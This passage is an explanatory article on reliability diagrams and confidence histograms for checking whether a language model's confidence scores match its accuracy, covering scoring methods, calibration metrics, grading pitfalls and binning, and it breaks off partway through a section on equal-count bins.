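# Reliability diagrams and confidence histograms for inspecting what a model knows about its own answers

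## Confidence, accuracy and the two plots

A reliability diagram is a graph that compares how confident a forecaster or computer model was with how often it was right. The accompanying confidence histogram is a bar chart of how many predictions received each level of confidence. Meteorologists first made such comparisons to check rain forecasts, and machine-learning researchers adopted them to check classifiers, which are programs that assign an input to one of several categories. Researchers now apply the same checks to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

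A language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so it is hard to tell them apart from the text alone. Something inside the model may still differ between the two cases, and the plots help check whether it does. A researcher takes a few hundred questions with known answers, records a confidence score for each of the model's answers, marks each answer right or wrong, and checks whether the answers with high scores tend to be right.

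### From logits to a confidence score

Before it writes a token, a language model computes one raw number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are logits. A higher logit means a likelier token, but logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $K$ is the number of tokens under comparison, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that is 1 by default. If the answers A, B, C and D to a multiple-choice question have logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, the softmax at $T = 1$ gives them probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The probability of A drops to 0.46 at $T = 2$ and rises to 0.86 at $T = 0.5$. As $T$ grows, all four probabilities approach 0.25, and as $T$ shrinks towards zero, the probability of A approaches 1.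 A ranks first at every temperature, so changing $T$ changes how confident the model looks but not which answer it ranks first. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this in a correction method called temperature scaling, which fits a single $T$ on held-out examples.

The softmax can be restricted to part of the vocabulary. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method that trains models to express their confidence in words, applies the softmax only to the logits of the number tokens from 0 to 100. Applying it only to the logits of the letters A to D gives the option probability, which is the probability of the model's chosen answer among a fixed set of options.

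An option probability is one kind of confidence score. A confidence score, as Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the term, expresses how likely a model's answer to a question is to be correct. It runs from 0 to 1. A stated confidence also qualifies, for example when the model writes "80%" after its answer. So does the output of a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's activations, the numbers its intermediate layers compute on the way to the logits. The probe in Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, has the form

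$$P(\text{correct} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations from one layer, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ is just the softmax for two options, right and wrong, with the logit of "wrong" fixed at zero.

The softmax produces positive numbers that add up to one, but this doesn't guarantee that answers scored 0.64 are right 64 percent of the time. Whether the scores match the model's accuracy has to be tested on data.

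### Calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ that its confidence score takes,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right, and likewise at every other level. This definition applies to groups of answers, not to individual ones. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) points out that a single answer with confidence 0.7 is off by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong, so only a confidence of 0 or 1 can match a single outcome. Ten answers with confidence 0.7 match perfectly if seven of them are right. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes the same explanation from the UK's Met Office, which used to tell the public that a dry day does not prove an 80 percent forecast of rain wrong, but that over a long run of such forecasts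 it should rain on about 80 percent of the days.

Model scores have so many decimal places that hardly any two answers share the same one, so researchers group nearby scores into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The definition covers only the answer the model chose. Silva Filho and colleagues also describe two stricter versions, one that applies the test to the probability of each class separately and one that applies it to all the probabilities at once. A model can pass the test on its chosen answers and fail the stricter versions.

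### The two plots on twenty answers

Suppose a model answers 20 four-option questions and its option probabilities happen to take only three values.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The confidence histogram plots the first two columns, with a bar of height 10 at 0.9 and bars of height 5 at 0.7 and 0.3. The reliability diagram plots the first column, confidence, on the horizontal axis and the fourth, accuracy, on the vertical axis. Its points are at (0.9, 0.7), (0.7, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.4). A diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) marks perfect calibration.

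Points below the diagonal of the reliability diagram mean the model was overconfident, or right less often than its scores implied, and points above it mean the model was underconfident. This model is overconfident at 0.9 and 0.7 and underconfident at 0.3. As Guo and colleagues note, a reliability diagram does not display how many answers fall in each bin, so the histogram is needed to judge how seriously to take each point. The point at 0.3 rests on only five answers. If one more of them had been wrong, accuracy in that bin would have been 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the model would have appeared overconfident there.

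The histogram also shows a collapsed confidence range, in which nearly all answers receive almost the same score, whether they are right or wrong. It appears as one tall bar with little or nothing around it. This fault may not be visible at all on the reliability diagram. If all 20 answers had a confidence of 0.6 instead, the diagram would have a single point, exactly on the diagonal, because the model got 12 of the 20 (60 percent) right. The model would be perfectly calibrated by the definition above, but its confidence would be useless for picking out the eight wrong answers.

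"Overconfident" has a second meaning. Silva Filho and colleagues use it for two-class classifiers whose probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, which puts the points below the diagonal on the right of the plot and above it on the left. In that sense, the 20 answers in the table are overconfident as a whole, because their scores range from 0.3 to 0.9 but their accuracies only from 0.4 to 0.7. From here on, overconfidence means confidence above accuracy, in a bin or on average.

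### Four summary numbers

Write $c_i$ for the confidence score of answer $i$, $y_i$ for its mark (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and $n$ for the number of answers. The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{signed gap} = \bar{c} - \bar{y}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average of the $n$ scores and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the $n$ marks, which is the accuracy. The signed gap is the average error, positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. In the example it is 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10. Lane considers the square of this gap a crude measure because errors in different parts of the diagram can cancel. In the example, the underconfident answers at 0.3 offset part of the overconfidence elsewhere.

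Expected calibration error, or ECE, removes the cancelling by taking the size of the gap in each bin before averaging:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The answers fall into $M$ bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. ECE is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. With the three confidence levels as bins, it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.15. ECE is always at least as large as the absolute value of the signed gap, and the two are equal when the bins are all overconfident or all underconfident.

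The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squared errors for both rain and no rain, so the original score is twice this one and runs up to 2. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to shade their forecasts. With this score, a forecaster does best on average by reporting honest probabilities, and anyone who tries to beat it using only zeros and ones is, in Brier's words, "fooling nobody but himself". Because the score combines calibration with the separation of right from wrong answers, statisticians often split it into parts.

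AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures separation alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

Here $n_+$ is the number of right answers, $n_-$ is the number of wrong ones, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 means no separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all of them would make a well-calibrated model poorly calibrated without changing its AUROC.

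The four numbers can disagree about which score is better. Here is the model from the table next to the collapsed version, in which every answer gets 0.6:

| | Three levels of confidence | 0.6 on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | +0.10 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The constant score has the best result on three of the four measures, although it carries no information about which answers are wrong. ECE alone would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC or the histogram is a better first check.

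### Origins in weather forecasting

The comparison of confidence with accuracy is about a century old. In 1920 Cleve Hallenbeck published a table of 123 rain forecasts grouped by tenths of probability. Silva Filho and colleagues, who reprint it, note that rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 percent. *Calibrate* (2022) describes the reliability diagram as a line plot of that table. Brier's 1950 paper has a similar table for 85 forecasts, in which it rained on only half the occasions when the forecast was 80 percent or more. It adds that one must also know how often forecasters use each level of probability, which is what the histogram shows. Meteorologists call this histogram a sharpness diagram. *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (2024) credits the reliability diagram to a 1963 paper by Sanders. In 1977 Murphy and Winkler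 reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that American weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities. In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana drew the diagrams for machine-learning classifiers, with histograms beside them, and found that the neural networks of the day were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that this was no longer true of newer networks, and *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) attributes a surge of interest in calibration to that finding. Lane counts 82 measures of calibration, with about ten new ones a year since then.

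### What makes the plots white-box

Hallenbeck needed only the forecasts and the weather, not a theory of how a forecaster's mind worked. For language models too, both plots and all four numbers use only a list of scores and a list of outcomes, regardless of where the scores came from. Whether they show anything about the inside of the model therefore depends entirely on the source of the scores.

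Researchers call a method white-box if it uses a model's internal quantities, such as logits and activations, and black-box if it uses only the text the model returns (*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, 2026). Option probabilities and probes are white-box scores, stated confidence is a black-box score, and one model can supply both kinds. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) asked models for yes-or-no predictions with a confidence rating from 1 to 10, rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1, and separately averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. A reliability diagram of the ratings would test the confidence the models state, while a diagram of the averages would test a quantity they compute even when nobody asks about confidence.

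Access to a model often determines which confidence scores can be used. Kale could test two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, only on stated confidence, but trained probes on five open models whose activations anyone can read. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) notes that many companies don't release token probabilities either. It instead asks the model for a confidence figure, or asks the same question several times and uses the agreement among the answers as the score. These scores can be plotted in reliability diagrams and histograms, but they are evidence about the model's output, and its internal state still has to be inferred.

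## Choosing the confidence score and marking the answers

Every answer in a reliability diagram needs a confidence score and a mark of right or wrong. A poor choice of either can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident or hide a real fault. The table lists the main candidates for the score.

| Score | How a researcher gets it | What it is a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Option probability | Read the probabilities of the option letters | The model writes this letter next |
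| String probability | Multiply the probabilities of all the answer's tokens | The model writes exactly this text |
| Meaning probability | Sample many answers, group those that mean the same, take the largest group's share | The model gives an answer with this meaning |
| P(True) | Show the model its own answer and read the probability of "true" | The model calls the answer true |
| Probe output | Train a small classifier on activations and marked answers | The answer is correct |
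| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number | Whatever the prompt asks about, usually that the answer is correct |

The first four are probabilities that the model produces a certain output, not that the output is right.

### Option probability

The option probability takes the least computation of the scores, because the model produces it in one step, before writing anything. It depends heavily on how the question is laid out. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models from the AI company Anthropic on questions with lettered options. The model saw all the options before choosing, and each one corresponded to a single token. In this format, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was well calibrated on a wide range of tests. Calibration improved with model size and with the addition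 of a few solved examples to the prompt (few-shot prompting).

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports that a model's calibration on multiple-choice questions became much worse when the last option was replaced with "none of the above", which the model chose too rarely. The paper points out that a multiple-choice question only requires the model to weigh a few concrete options against each other. Good calibration on such questions therefore doesn't show that the model can judge an answer without alternatives to compare it with.

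There are also two ways to compute the score, and papers often give both the same name. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, write them as

$$\hat{p}_{\text{raw}} = P(\ell^*), \qquad \hat{p}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{P(\ell^*)}{\sum_{\ell \in L} P(\ell)}$$

where $\ell^*$ is the letter the model chose and $L$ is the set of valid letters. Suppose a prompt asks the model to think step by step, so that its likeliest first token is a word like "Let" or "First". If the four letters together have a probability of 0.10 and B has 0.09 of it, the raw score is 0.09 and the renormalised score is 0.90. The renormalised score is the probability of B given that the next token is a letter. It hides the fact that 90 percent of the model's probability was on other tokens.

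Karmakar and Chatterjee measured how much this matters by testing five small open models that were instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions). They ran each model on five datasets with five prompt wordings, using 500 questions for each of the 125 combinations. Switching between the two definitions changed ECE by 0.149 on average and by more than 0.2 in 24 percent of combinations. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B looked badly calibrated with raw scores (an ECE of 0.891) and well calibrated with renormalised ones (0.066).

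They recommend the renormalised version for comparisons between papers. The total probability on the letters is also worth recording. When that total is low, the model was probably about to write something else first, and its eventual answer may differ from the letter that initially ranked highest.

### Probabilities of strings and of meanings

Open-ended questions have no fixed set of options. The obvious substitute is the probability of the whole answer string, which is the product of its token probabilities:

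$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{i} p(z_i \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $z_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer $z$. Long answers get low scores because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below one. If every token has probability 0.9, a three-token answer scores 0.73 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12, regardless of whether they are correct. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) notes that string probabilities correlate poorly with correctness on open-ended questions. It attributes this to the way the score combines tokens, since token probabilities on multiple-choice questions remain comparatively well calibrated. Averaging the token probabilities removes most of the length effect, but the average isn't the probability of any event, so there is little reason to expect it to fall on the diagonal, though it may still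 rank answers usefully.

String probability also splits one answer across many phrasings. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give 0.4 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris", 0.2 to "The capital of France is Paris" and 0.1 to "Rome". The best string has only 0.4, although 0.9 of the probability is on answers that mean Paris. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define the probability of a meaning $k$ as the sum over all strings that express it:

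$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The function $B_x$ sorts each string into a class of equivalent answers. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its strings, which are too numerous to list, so it is estimated by sampling. The model answers each question 50 times at temperature 1, the answers are grouped by meaning, and the largest group's share is used as the confidence. This procedure needs only the model's text, but because sampling at temperature 1 follows the model's own probabilities, the share estimates the probability the model assigns to that class. The estimate is rough for any single question, with a sampling error of about 0.06 when the true share is 0.7.

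Nakkiran and colleagues give a reason to expect this score to be calibrated in base models, which have learned only to predict text. Suppose a model puts 70 percent of its probability on one meaning for a group of questions, but that meaning is right only 60 percent of the time. Moving some probability away from that meaning on all these questions would reduce the model's training loss, the penalty for giving low probability to the text that actually follows. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It assumes that training finds the easy improvements. It also assumes that this adjustment is easy if the model can predict, before its first token, how its answers will divide among meanings, even if it can't predict which meaning is correct.

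If the argument holds, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Calibration could fail when a model reasons at length before answering, because the final answer is hard to predict at the start. It could also fail after reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximize reward rather than to match the probabilities of text.

The test consisted of over 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions, up to 10,000 from each dataset, came from two mathematics datasets (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Every prompt contained five solved examples. Models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, on the mathematics questions, after step-by-step reasoning. For sentence answers, another language model extracted the core answer, and on factual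 questions it also judged which answers meant the same.

Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Preference training may be part of the cause. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base version and one trained to imitate example responses were better calibrated than one that had also had preference training (direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the responses people prefer). This is only one family of models, but the result fits the theory, because the first two stages train on text probabilities and preference training does not.

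Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics were underconfident. Their most common final answer was almost always right on GSM8K, but a sizeable share of the samples gave a different answer, so confidence was well below accuracy. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

In a more direct test, small add-ons to five Qwen base models were trained to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how each model's answers would be distributed. Where the add-on predicted poorly, the model's calibration also tended to be poor. This happened when the models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in sentences.

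These results cover one score and four datasets. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect worse calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, because common text often supports the wrong answer. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on that dataset with lettered options, so good calibration with one score doesn't guarantee it with another. The score and the mark also apply only to the most common answer, and a reader who sees a single sampled answer may be seeing a different one.

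### Asking the model to judge its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues turned open-ended questions into multiple-choice ones. They had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and the proposed answer in a second prompt and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The confidence score, which they called P(True), was the probability the model assigned to (A). They tried this method on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, mathematics problems and programming tasks.

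For the 52-billion-parameter model, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, but without solved examples the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC, so the scores already separated right from wrong answers to some extent without them. Performance on short-answer tasks also improved when the prompt showed five of the model's sampled answers before asking about one of them. The benefit was smaller for long answers such as computer programs.

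Models had more difficulty judging their own answers than answers from elsewhere. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the samples came from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own mistakes lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, or that the model is overconfident about what it wrote.

Kadavath and colleagues studied mostly base models. In a short experiment on models trained with human feedback, they found that option probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but that temperature scaling with $T = 2.5$ largely corrected this on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that a single temperature couldn't correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in three ways and found instruction-tuned models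 significantly worse calibrated than base models in all three. The paper also describes a useful check for bias towards a model's own answers, which presents the same answer once as the model's reply and once inside the user's message. Higher confidence in the first case would suggest such a bias.

The link between model size and calibration also looks less general than it did in 2022. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between a base model's accuracy and its calibration error when they used meaning probabilities and direct answers. For self-judgement, *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* points out that most evaluations have used large proprietary models and general-knowledge questions, so there is little evidence on small models and specialised subjects.

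### A probe on the activations

A probe is the only score in the table that is trained directly on answers marked right or wrong. Its meaning depends on when the activations are taken. Kale trained separate probes on activations from before and after the model answered. The earlier probe estimates whether the model will get the question right, and the later one estimates whether the answer it has just given is right. A label such as "probe confidence" on a diagram could refer to either.

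Training a probe requires marked answers. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used 20,000 to train one for models that answer questions about images. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. Training also includes each question with the image blacked out, and penalizes the probe if its confidence in a correct answer isn't sufficiently higher with the real image. This is meant to lower confidence in answers that the model could have guessed from the question's wording alone.

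All the training questions came from one dataset, while the test set added six others. This matters because a probe can fail on unfamiliar material. Kadavath and colleagues had documented the problem with P(IK), short for "I know", an extra output that predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. It isn't a pure probe, because they retrained the whole model along with the new output, but it has the same need for labels. They trained one version on trivia only and another on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction (a dataset called LAMBADA) and programming:

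| Test task | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier | Four tasks: AUROC | Four tasks: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Word prediction | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the probe trained on trivia ranked questions very well but had a mediocre Brier score, so its ranking carried over to the new task better than its level of confidence did. On word prediction, its confidence scores were uniformly low, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would give. A good reliability diagram on the probe's training task is therefore weak evidence about other tasks.

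A high score may not reflect knowledge in the ordinary sense. Kadavath and colleagues credit the AI researcher Owain Evans with an example. If a model is asked to name a composite number (one with divisors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100 and picks at random, it will be right about three times in four. A probe could correctly predict 0.75 for this question even if the model knows nothing about composite numbers.

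### Stated confidence for comparison

ffrench-Constant (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used stated confidence, which needs no access to a model's internals, to compare 15 leading models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unknowable. The benchmark's baseline is a Brier score of 0.1875, which is what someone guessing among four options would get by always reporting 25 percent. Several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than this, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

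The confidence a model states depends on how the request is worded, so Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for it both as a decimal between 0 and 1 and as a percentage. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question, all five of their main models stated confidence above their accuracy in both formats, but the size of the gap varied. For Llama-3.2-3B, it was 60 percentage points in one format and 32 in the other, although the first figure averages three wordings of the questions and the second uses only one. A diagram of stated confidence should include the exact prompt.

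### Choosing the questions

The plots should use only questions that played no part in fitting the score. Fitting includes setting the temperature in temperature scaling and training a probe's weights, as well as less obvious choices such as which layer to probe. Kale trained probes at several layers and, for each model, reported the one with the lowest ECE on validation data. If a researcher instead picks the best layer using the test questions, its probe will look better than it is, because some of its advantage on those questions is luck.

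The mix of easy and hard questions can also change how well calibrated a model appears. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that they were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A model with a signed gap of +0.20 on hard questions and −0.05 on easy ones would have an overall gap of zero on a test with 20 percent hard questions, and +0.15 on a test with 80 percent. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) give this dependence on the test questions as one reason they consider calibration an insufficient measure. It is at least a reason to plot easy and hard questions separately, or to choose a mix close to the one expected in use.

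Kale built test sets in which neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65 percent, to keep the calibration estimates stable, but balancing the answers this way also changes the accuracy that the confidence scores have to match. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90 percent of the time. If a researcher discards right answers until only 65 percent of those remaining are right, this perfectly calibrated model appears overconfident by 25 percentage points. Discarding right answers at random does not change AUROC on average, so balanced test sets are better suited to measuring how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones than to measuring calibration.

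A reliability diagram made with one prompt wording describes the model with that prompt, and the model's accuracy can change with another wording. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit of ten instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B's accuracy on a sentiment test varied by 50 percentage points across four wordings, while Phi-4-mini, about half its size, varied by 8. Model size did not reliably predict how sensitive a model was to wording.

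Repeated samples of one question are not independent. If a model answers 100 questions 50 times each, it produces 5,000 answers, but a question it gets wrong once it will probably get wrong again. Statisticians approximate the effective number of independent answers as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $m$ is the number of samples per question, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the marks of two answers to the same question. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 5,000 answers are worth about 196. A histogram of all 5,000 would make the bins look far better supported than they are. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid the problem by reducing the 50 samples to a single point per question. When a researcher trains a probe on repeated samples, all the samples of one question also have to be on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise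 the probe can score well by recognising the question.

### Marking the answers

Marking the answers produced one of the largest errors in Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit. Their default grader looked for the model's chosen letter at the start of its response. This worked on ARC-Challenge, a four-option science test, until they worded the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning. Responses then began with words like "Let" or "Looking", and the grader marked most of them as wrong. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 0.796 to 0.142, which is worse than random guessing.

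They then changed only the grading. A program that searched the same responses for phrases such as "Final answer" raised measured average accuracy to 0.755. Appending "Final answer:" to each response and having the model add a single letter after it raised the figure to 0.808. So the models had not become worse at answering the questions. If their confidence scores had averaged 0.80, the first grader would have produced a signed gap of about +0.66 for models that were close to calibrated on average.

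Smaller errors are harder to notice and can still mislead. Suppose a bin of the reliability diagram holds 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.98, and 980 of them really are right. A grader that rejects 8 percent of right answers, perhaps because it compares strings and doesn't accept "Washington" for "George Washington", rejects about 78 of the 980. About 902 remain, so measured accuracy is 0.90. The model appears overconfident by 8 points, but the error is entirely the grader's. More generally,

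$$a_{\text{measured}} = a(1-f) + (1-a)g$$

where $a$ is the true accuracy in the bin, $f$ is the share of right answers the grader rejects, and $g$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Wrongly rejected answers do most damage in the high-confidence bins of a well-calibrated model, because most of the right answers are there. Wrongly accepted ones do most damage at the low end. With $f = g = 0.08$, a perfectly calibrated model's curve would run from 0.08 at zero confidence to 0.92 at full confidence, and it would look as if the model's scores were too extreme. A researcher who used temperature scaling to correct this would make good scores worse.

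The equation also works in reverse. Marking a sample by hand gives estimates of $f$ and $g$, and

$$a = \frac{a_{\text{measured}} - g}{1 - f - g}$$

recovers the true accuracy. In the example, 0.902 divided by 0.92 gives back 0.98. This assumes that the error rates are the same for the whole bin.

Many researchers now use a language model as the grader, because it can recognise a right answer in unfamiliar wording. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini for all their datasets and checked it against 350 answers marked by people. The grades matched on 98.3 percent of them, leaving about six disagreements. Six errors would have little effect on average accuracy, but they could matter if they were all in the same bin. If all six were right answers that the grader rejected in a high-confidence bin of 75, measured accuracy there would be 8 points too low. Checking answers by hand in the bins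 that the conclusion depends on, especially the top one, is better than relying on one overall agreement rate.

Probes make grading errors harder to detect because they learn to predict the marks in their training data. If a grader consistently rejects a certain kind of right answer, the probe can learn to give such answers low confidence. When the same grader marks the test answers, the diagram may show excellent calibration even though the confidence scores and the measured accuracy both reflect the grader's error.

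### Missing scores and unusable outputs

Some answers can't be plotted because the model doesn't give a usable score. Karmakar and Chatterjee recorded how often their program could extract a number when they asked a model to state its confidence. For Mistral-7B, the rate ranged from 0.2 percent to 100 percent depending on the dataset and the wording. The worst failures came from one wording of the questions, which had rates below 50 percent on all five datasets.

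An average over a model's cells hides this. Karmakar and Chatterjee say that a single parse rate for Mistral-7B would look moderate, at 0.6 to 0.7, while leaving out roughly 20 to 25 percent of its stated scores, but the rates in their table imply a loss of about a third. One Phi-4-mini cell also lost 24 percent of its scores. They excluded any cell with a parse rate below 80 percent from their calibration averages, and they recommend publishing the rate for each cell. Changing the request sometimes raises the parse rate. Under the worst wording, asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised Mistral-7B's rate on ARC-Challenge from 21 to 78 percent.

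Internal scores are less prone to this problem but can have gaps, because software often returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Karmakar and Chatterjee requested the top 200, and on MMLU-Pro that list included all ten option letters for only 79 percent of questions. The missing letters had very little probability, so leaving them out had little effect on the renormalised scores, but the effect might be larger with a much shorter list.

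Sometimes the answer itself is unusable. Nakkiran and colleagues found that some models reasoned at length on mathematics questions even when the prompt asked for a short answer, so they excluded responses with more than 15 characters before the first line break. This was reasonable because they wanted to compare direct answers with reasoned ones. In a test of how reliable a model is in use, excluding responses that ignored instructions would make the model look more reliable than it is.

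Models may fail to give a confidence score more often on questions they find difficult, so the missing scores may not be a random sample, and leaving those answers out can distort the diagram. Answers without a score can still be marked right or wrong, so this can be checked by comparing their accuracy with that of the scored answers. Suppose 80 of 100 answers have a score, and 68 of those 80 (85 percent) are right, but only 8 of the other 20 are. The diagram would then show 85 percent accuracy, while the model's accuracy on the full test was 76 percent.

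## Drawing the reliability diagram

Once every answer has a confidence score and a mark, drawing the diagram takes five steps.

1. Sort the answers by confidence score.
2. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, so that each answer falls into exactly one.
3. For each bin, calculate the mean confidence and the accuracy, and plot the accuracy at the mean confidence.
4. Show how many answers each bin holds, usually in a histogram under the diagram.
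5. Add an interval to each point to show how far chance could have moved it.

Take 1,000 answers to four-option questions, scored by option probability. Five bins of width 0.2 give these results:

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 50 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.065 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.050 |
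| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.035 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 650 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.016 |

The bin from 0 to 0.2 is empty, because the largest of four probabilities that add up to one can't be below 0.25. Over all 1,000 answers, mean confidence is 0.8265 and accuracy is 0.695. The ECE is 0.1315, the same as the signed gap, because the other four bins are all overconfident.

When a score such as 0.6 falls exactly on the boundary between two bins, we need a rule for which bin it goes in. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) uses the common rule that each bin includes its lower edge but not its upper edge, except for the last bin, which also includes 1.

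Some researchers plot each point at the centre of its bin. Lane advises against this because the scores may not be spread evenly through the bin. In the example, using bin centres would put the first point at (0.3, 0.30), on the diagonal, and the last at (0.9, 0.80), shrinking the largest gap from 0.15 to 0.10. Lane also finds line plots easier to read than the more common bar charts. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, plot the gap itself, so that perfect calibration is a flat line at zero. This makes small gaps easier to see. Nakkiran and colleagues add a cross at the overall mean confidence and accuracy, which would be at (0.83, 0.70) here. Its vertical offset from the diagonal is the signed gap.

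### Equal-width and equal-count bins

The bins in the table have equal width. The alternative is equal-count bins, and five of these would hold 200 answers each. The lowest would combine all 150 answers below 0.6 with 50 from the next range, and three of the five would lie entirely above 0.8.

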